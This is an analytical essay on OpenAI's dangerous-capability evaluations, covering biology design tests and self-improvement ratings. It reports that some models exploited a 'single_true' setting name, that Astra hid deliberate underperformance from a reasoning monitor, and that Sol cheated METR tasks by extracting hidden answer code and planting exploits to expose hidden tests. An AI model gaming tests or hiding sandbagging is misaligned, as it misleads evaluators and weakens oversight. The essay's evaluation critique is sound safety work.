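In the protein-binding test, OpenAI gives the model five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target. The five are at least 85% alike, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, gave all of them high confidence scores. Laboratory experiments had shown that exactly one protein in each set of five binds, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many bind. A task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

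OpenAI doesn't explain how it grades an answer that names two or three candidates, but arithmetic on blind guessing helps to work this out.

| How a guesser with no knowledge of biology answers | Chance of success within four attempts |
|---|---|
| Names one candidate at random | 59% |
| Names a random group of any size, with credit only for the exact answer | 12% |
| Always names several candidates, with credit only for the exact answer | 0% |

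The first figure is 1 − (4/5)<sup>4</sup>. For the second, there are 31 possible groups of one to five candidates, and only one is correct. The figure is therefore 1 − (30/31)<sup>4</sup>.

All the models did worse than the 12% guesser. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5%, GPT-5.5 0.4%, GPT-5.5 Pro 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. The August version of Sol scored 5.27%, and OpenAI reports 0.0% for both Astra and its helpful-only version. If Sol solved 7.6% of tasks within four attempts, its average success rate on a single attempt would be between 1.9% and 7.6%, compared with 20% for someone who named one candidate at random.

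The most likely explanation for these low scores is that OpenAI requires the exact answer and the models usually name several candidates, or none. If so, the test mostly measures whether a model works out how many proteins to name. Bad luck can't explain scores this low over hundreds of tasks. Ignorance of biology can't either, because it would only lower the scores to the level of guessing.

One sentence in the prompt could change the result. If OpenAI told a model with no skill that exactly one candidate binds, the model would score 59% by guessing, almost twice the threshold. So even though Sol scored 22 points below the threshold, a better prompt could still raise its score past it. But a score of 59% would not show that the model is dangerous, since guessing alone can produce it.

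OpenAI has a good reason not to tell the model how many of the five candidates work: real binders are rare, and a researcher doesn't know the number in advance. But OpenAI could ask the model which candidate to test first, as an expert who could run only one experiment would ask, and score only that choice. The model could answer without knowing the number, and guessing would score 20%. If each of the 492 target sites in the data supplied one task, a blind guesser would nearly always score between 16% and 24%, so 30% would be clear evidence of skill.

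OpenAI has since found another problem with the number. It read the transcripts and saw that some interim versions of its models had worked out that there was one binder, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI doesn't say which versions these were or how they scored. If Sol had noticed the name in 13% of tasks and then guessed blindly, that alone would give a score of 7.6%. It is therefore possible that Sol's small lead over earlier models had nothing to do with biology.

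OpenAI retired the test in September. In November it published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on designs by a later model, GPT-6.2, bound to five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking one out of five near-identical proteins. Even so, few readers of a card reporting 0.0% on protein binding would have expected the next model in the family to design proteins that bind.

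### Flat scores on the other two tests

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on the virus-packaging test. Sol had a graphics processor and Astra only an ordinary one, yet their scores differed by 0.001. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's models improved much more at other biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-Rosalind, a biology product offered to approved organisations. Between version 5.5 and version 6, its score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% on medicinal chemistry and from 16.7% to 37.7% on genomics.

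Perhaps every model fits the same simple kind of predictor to the 5,000 examples and stops there. A specialist might get further with the same model by suggesting better methods. The laboratory data may also limit the score. If two runs of the experiment agreed with each other at a correlation of *r*, even a perfect predictor of the true values could score only about √*r*. If *r* were below 0.36, no model could reach the threshold of 0.600, however dangerous it was. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how well repeated experiments agree and what a skilled person scores on the same data.

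In the DNA test, the model starts from random sequences of 3,000 units and designs sequences that certain proteins should bind strongly. It wins a task if its design scores higher than one from Ledidi, a free design program. Sol won 13.7% of 550 tasks, GPT-5.4 had won 12.82%, and Astra won 11.27%. OpenAI didn't list the model's tools in its description of the test. An expert would presumably give the model Ledidi and ask it to improve on the program's best design, so the test understates what the two could do together.

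OpenAI retired this test too, because it scored the designs with another AI model's predictions. A better score might therefore show only that the model had learned to copy the predictor's mistakes.

### The replacement tests

For Astra, OpenAI kept the virus-packaging test and added three tests built on unpublished laboratory results, which a model can't look up. In the first, the model receives measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein called SHP2 and predicts how the rest affect the protein's function. In the second, it predicts the results of a cell-entry screen. In the third, it predicts which mutations will appear next as viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside their hosts.

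| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | Not reported | 0.534 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.273 |
| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 13.13 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

None of the models crossed a threshold. These results are better evidence than July's because OpenAI measured how much refusals, one source of the elicitation gap, affected the scores. Removing Astra's refusals raised its cell-entry score by 0.03, which left it 0.30 short of the threshold. It improved the virus-evolution score by 0.55, but Astra needed an improvement of 3.73. On protein function, the helpful-only version, which had its refusals removed, did worse. That could be noise or damage from the retraining, and OpenAI sensibly reported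 the better of the two results. Refusals therefore can't explain Astra's low scores on these three tests.

Refusals do matter on the tacit-knowledge test. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as Astra but refuses less, scored 78.3% before any adjustment, compared with Astra's 63.3%.

The virus-evolution score measures how low a probability the model gave to the mutations that occurred. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it averages the score over mutations or uses natural logarithms. If it does both, the helpful-only Astra gave the real mutations about a twenty-fourth of the probability that the threshold requires. That gap is wide, but OpenAI set the threshold partly from a baseline that used mutation patterns seen in other runs of the same experiment. The models apparently didn't have that data, and an expert with a laboratory might.

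The older Sol beat Astra on virus evolution, and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, beat the ordinary version of Astra on three of the four tests. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals or run counts for any of the four, so these differences may be noise. It gives human scores for the High tests but not for these. The Critical threshold is about how much a model adds to an expert's ability, so the most direct test would compare experts working with and without Astra.

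OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Luna didn't need separate testing because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. This assumes that a model with less practical laboratory knowledge is also worse at biological design. That is probably true of a smaller model in the same family, but the flat scores on the design tests give little evidence that the two skills are linked.

### SecureBio's tests

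SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before several releases. Two safeguards can affect its results. Filters outside the model block requests that look hazardous, and OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters for the assessment. SecureBio also tested a helpful-only version of Sol, which it calls "railfree".

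The table compares the scores that OpenAI published from SecureBio's work in July and September. The first three benchmarks are sets of expert-level questions. The last, ReproBAIT, requires the model to rebuild AI models from published biology papers.

| Benchmark | Sol, July card | Sol, Astra card | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 53.5% | Not given | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 68.4% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
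| World-Class Bio | 68.3% | 67.6% | 59.2% |
| ReproBAIT | 85% | 69% | 83% |

Sol's ReproBAIT score fell by 16 points between the July and September cards, although the released model had not changed, and neither card explains why. The September figure covers six tasks that SecureBio also gave to Astra. In July, SecureBio may have used a different version of Sol or a different set of tasks. Astra is much better than Sol at this work by the September figure, but about equal by the July figure.

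Astra's World-Class Bio score was originally 61.6%. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected it on 30 October because SecureBio had let Astra, but not the other models, search the web. The correction makes the comparison between models fair, but the higher score is more relevant to a below-threshold verdict because an attacker can search the web. The 2.4-point difference between the two scores is also a rough estimate of how much browsing helps on such questions.

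SecureBio's benchmarks have no indicative thresholds for Critical, so they can't confirm or overturn OpenAI's verdict. Its assessment that Sol could substantially help some laboratory experts is more informative, because the Critical threshold assumes expertise. But Critical also requires a highly dangerous new agent, and SecureBio found important weaknesses in Sol's judgement, communication and handling of risk. In another report on OpenAI models, SecureBio warned that the models' strong reasoning could help experts with sophisticated planning. SecureBio's findings are compatible with a rating below Critical, but they suggest Sol is closer to the threshold than a score of 0 out of 3 implies.

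GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, is the latest model that SecureBio has assessed. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological capability, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had 18 days between first access and its final report, a short time to look for a model's limits. An early version with the filters off rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies make. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The second version's raw score would have been zero, even though the underlying model was the same.

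### The chance that a model held back

Astra scored lower than Sol on protein binding, DNA design and virus evolution, although it is stronger at most other work. Deliberate underperformance could explain these results, but OpenAI didn't find that Astra had held back, and a confusing answer format or ordinary noise is more likely.

But OpenAI is less able to rule out sandbagging in Astra than it was in Sol. It instructed both models to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to,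 but not that it would do so on its own initiative.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reads its biology results as slightly worse on the tests for High and slightly better overall on the tests for Critical. He worries about sandbagging in these tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident that they don't. OpenAI rates both the new Astra and its smaller sibling High in biology in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

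### Abilities outside the Critical tests

The four tests that OpenAI counts towards Critical all measure how well a model predicts biological results. None measures creative ideation, which OpenAI names in the Astra card as another bottleneck for an expert. They also don't measure the second route to Critical, in which a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole cycle by itself, so a model could stay below all four thresholds and still be Critical by that route.

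OpenAI began to fill these gaps with GPT-6.2. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in one new test the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it must invent methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for novelty and accuracy. Sequitur Research, an outside group, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own with harmless organisms. OpenAI describes all three tests as exploratory.

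The below-Critical verdict on Astra is better supported than July's verdict on Sol, because Astra's margins on three of the four tests are much larger than the measured effect of refusals. The verdicts on both models cover biological design far better than autonomous laboratory work, which OpenAI's published case leaves mostly untested.

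## Worked verdict on AI self-improvement: rated below High

OpenAI rates GPT-5.6, Astra and the two smaller GPT-6 models below High in AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. That threshold describes an effect on a whole research organisation, but OpenAI's tests measure how well a model does individual tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain in its system cards how it infers the effect from the test results.

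### What score could show that a model falls short

If a model fixes 60% of a set of research bugs, a reader would need to know how many of them a mid-career engineer would fix before concluding that the model is a worse assistant. For most of its laboratory tests in biology, OpenAI gets this kind of comparison by giving the test to human experts.

Even with a human score, the comparison depends on speed and the number of tasks attempted. An assistant that finishes 60% of its tasks but attempts ten times as many might speed up a researcher more than an engineer who finishes 90%. It might also slow the researcher down, if checking which results are right takes longer than doing the work. An engineer also does things that a task score leaves out, such as noticing that an experiment isn't worth running.

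The most direct test would give some researchers the model and others a human engineer for several months, then compare what they produced. This would be expensive, and research output is hard to compare. A control group would also be difficult to find, because most OpenAI researchers now use AI agents every day and no longer work as they did in 2024.

Without such an experiment, low task scores are convincing only if the model does so badly at an engineer's everyday work that no amount of speed could make up for it. That was plainly true of early language models, but OpenAI needs a more careful argument for models that already fix bugs its own researchers spent days on.

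### The tests in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI replaced its self-improvement tests when it released GPT-5.6. Models were scoring close to full marks on an older test, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, turned out to contain some problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Impossible problems lower every model's score, so any earlier below-High rating that relied on OPQA had less support than it seemed to.

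Replacing a saturated test is good practice because the test can no longer tell strong models apart. But saturation is also evidence of capability, and in cybersecurity, near-perfect scores on the hacking challenges helped put Sol in the High category. OpenAI doesn't discuss whether saturating Monorepo-Bench brought its models closer to High in self-improvement. The blogger thezvi wrote that "the goalposts keep moving", though he judged Sol's gains on the new tests incremental.

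| Test | What the model has to do | What a top score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | It fixed every bug |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip) for OpenAI's own hardware | Not stated |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one graphics processor | Training takes no time at all, which is impossible |
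| PostTrainBench Lite | Take a small model that has had only basic training and improve it on a chosen benchmark | It matched or beat the instruction-tuned version of the same model |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | It ranked above a set of strong AI solutions |

Only the NanoGPT test comes with a human result. The score is the share of the original training time saved, and OpenAI gives the best human solution as 72.38%, or about 3.6 times faster training. That solution is a record from a public project, so it doesn't show what a typical mid-career engineer would manage in the same conditions. It has also been online since November 2024, and a model may have seen it in training. This would make the model look more capable than it is, which is a safer error here than understating its capability.

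The scoring of PostTrainBench Lite can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model gets no extra credit for training a small model better than the people who tuned the reference version did. Suppose the untrained version of the small model scores 20% on a benchmark and the instruction-tuned version scores 60%. A tested model that gets the small model to 50% earns 0.75, and one that gets it to 60% or 80% earns the maximum of 1.

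In the July card, OpenAI describes Sol's results in words and leaves the figures to charts. It says that Sol improved "meaningfully" on GPT-5.5 at debugging, performed strongly on kernels, and did better at both training tasks. It doesn't comment on the competition results. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index that combines OpenAI's tests, but we can't tell from this one-generation gain how far Sol still was from High.

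### One threshold, with no number

OpenAI names an indicative threshold for every test in the biology section of the GPT-5.6 card and explains where each threshold came from, but it names none in the self-improvement section.

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra's score of 78.05% on the debugging test was below the indicative threshold for High. The card doesn't give the threshold, and it mentions no threshold for the other four tests.

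A score of 78.05% matches 32 bugs fixed out of 41. Astra would have needed to fix one more bug to reach a threshold of 80%, or seven more to reach 95%. A different set of 41 equally difficult bugs could have moved the score by about 13 points in either direction, so a threshold below about 90% would leave the result in doubt. Without knowing the threshold, readers can't calculate how far Astra fell short and compare that with what better elicitation might add.

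OpenAI's explanation doesn't help much. In both cards, it writes that the models solve only a subset of the difficult debugging tasks, so research debugging is "not fully solved". But the threshold doesn't require a model to solve every bug, and a strong engineer who had never seen these experiments would presumably leave some of the 41 unfixed too.

OpenAI gives two other reasons in the July card. The first is that the models often fall back on a narrow range of strategies when improving another model, and can't yet reliably carry out a full training recipe across different models and goals. This is evidence for a rating below High, since a good research engineer could carry out such a recipe. The second is that the NanoGPT test is too small to demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's largest models. Even a perfect score couldn't have shown this ability,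 so the result can't count as evidence that Sol lacks it.

The tests may also differ from how OpenAI's staff work. OpenAI describes a single agent attempting each task and doesn't say whether that agent could start subagents, as Astra could in the expert-led hacking tests. Many OpenAI researchers run several agents at once, so a test with one agent could easily understate the model's effect on their work.

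OpenAI published no thresholds and gives no scores in the text, so its July verdict rests mainly on its own judgement about the weaknesses it saw. The only outside evidence it cites in that section comes from METR.

### METR's three estimates

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it couldn't get a reliable figure for Sol because Sol cheated so often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

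| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the same ten attempts could put these tasks beyond the model's horizon, at it or well within it, depending on how the tester treats cheating.

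Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With different instructions, Sol might have attempted the same tasks without cheating and completed some of them.

Counting cheating as success can overstate what a model can do, because finding a file that contains the answer takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so its interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. METR can also only remove the cheating it detects. If it missed some, it counted those attempts as successes, and even the figure of 11.3 hours could be too high.

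Cheating affects a capability score much as refusing does, since both hide what the model could have done. In biology, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model. Counting Sol's cheating the same way would put its time horizon above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Nobody thinks that is Sol's real ability. METR's tasks couldn't measure a horizon that long either, because only five of the 228 are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

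Counting cheating as failure is easier to justify for AI self-improvement than for cybersecurity, because the High threshold is about how useful the model is to researchers, and code that only appears to work is no use to them. But OpenAI's researchers can reword their instructions, check the results and train the next version to cheat less, so this weakness may not last long.

The estimates of Sol's time horizon have very different implications for the High rating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released five months earlier. Sol would then fail more than half of the tasks that take a person two days. With a horizon of 71 hours, it would complete more than half of the tasks that take a person a full week, which sounds a lot like a capable assistant.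 Nobody has published a way to convert a time horizon into a number of research engineers, but anyone using METR's result to decide whether Sol is High would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth, and METR says that none of them is a robust measurement.

### What METR concluded and what it disclosed

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is probably right, and Thezvi also thought Critical could be ruled out. But METR relied partly on information from OpenAI, and it didn't give a view on whether Sol is High.

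METR's conclusion that Sol wouldn't fully automate AI research is compatible with Sol being High. A model could help every researcher as much as a good engineer would and still be a long way from replacing them all. This is easy to miss in the system card, because OpenAI summarises the conclusion accurately but puts it at the end of the section that supports a below-High rating.

METR's post is nevertheless a good example of stating the elicitation premise openly. METR lists what OpenAI provided, including the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers. It reports the result under each way of scoring, with an interval where it has one, so a reader can see which assumption changes the answer and by how much. It also says plainly that the measurement failed. OpenAI gives nothing comparable for its own five tests.

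METR also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

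METR doesn't say how much work it put into getting honest attempts out of Sol, for example by rewording the tasks, or whether Sol cheated less in Codex than in METR's own scaffold. Knowing either would help readers judge how far above 11.3 hours the real figure might be.

### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, three days after it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

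OpenAI says the claim is based on its own measurements, which it calls preliminary. These measurements come from the daily work of its research organisation, so they are closer to what the High threshold describes than any of the five tests is.

By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. One team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments.

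Agents still need human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people also still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

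OpenAI doesn't say which models did this work. Sol and its predecessors probably did most of it, because OpenAI restricted its staff's use of Astra in August.

### Whether the milestone and the rating are consistent

The below-High rating and the intern claim can both be true. An intern who needs well-defined tasks is less useful than a very capable engineer, who can turn a vague idea into a plan and notice when a task makes no sense. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of its agents' output. It also expects overall progress to speed up less than the usage figures suggest, because computing power and the hardest tasks to automate will limit it.

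However, some of the evidence that seems to separate the two doesn't. A mid-career engineer who assists a researcher also works under direction, and often does well-defined tasks that last a few days. People still set research priorities at OpenAI, which is a good reason to think its models are below Critical, but this has little bearing on High because the assistant in that threshold doesn't have to set them.

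The figure on interventions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even a good engineer who spends most of a day on a task for a researcher will probably hear from the researcher at least once. OpenAI doesn't say whether a typical intervention saved a failing attempt or just answered a question. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, which matter as much as successful ones to a researcher deciding what to delegate.

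The 3.1 workdays are the strongest reason to doubt the rating. If OpenAI's researchers shared the agents equally, each would have about three working for them full time. Three such agents would equal one strong engineer if each did about a third as much useful work per hour as the engineer. They may do far less, because agents can spend hours repeating failed approaches or waiting for an experiment to finish. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. OpenAI could estimate how much useful work agents do per hour by comparing how long similar projects took in 2024 and in 2026, but it has not published such a comparison.

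One demonstration suggests that the value is sometimes high. The Decoder reports that Sol carried out the later stages of training for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, after a fairly loose instruction. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close". This is a single success chosen for a presentation, and OpenAI doesn't mention it in the self-improvement section of the card. But it is the kind of work the threshold is about, so it still counts as evidence despite a failure rate on 41 bugs.

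OpenAI's September post doesn't mention the High threshold for self-improvement, and the Astra card, published three days earlier, doesn't include the usage figures. The card's self-improvement section relies on the same five tests as in July and reports no outside evaluation. So OpenAI has never publicly explained why a system that does several days of a skilled researcher's work, and is used constantly across the organisation, has less effect than giving each researcher one good assistant. OpenAI may have an explanation, and the rating may be correct, but the published evidence doesn't show that it is.

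In biology, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, without definitive evidence. By the same standard, Sol and Astra would probably be rated High in self-improvement. This would require little extra from OpenAI, because both models already need the same security controls for their High ratings in biology. For the same reason, a mistaken below-High rating in self-improvement currently leaves few protections missing.

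The rating will matter more as OpenAI gets closer to its 2028 goal of an automated researcher. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a High rating is the last formal warning before that point. An automated researcher that chose its own questions would be more useful than the assistant described in the High threshold, so OpenAI should rate a model High before it announces such a researcher.
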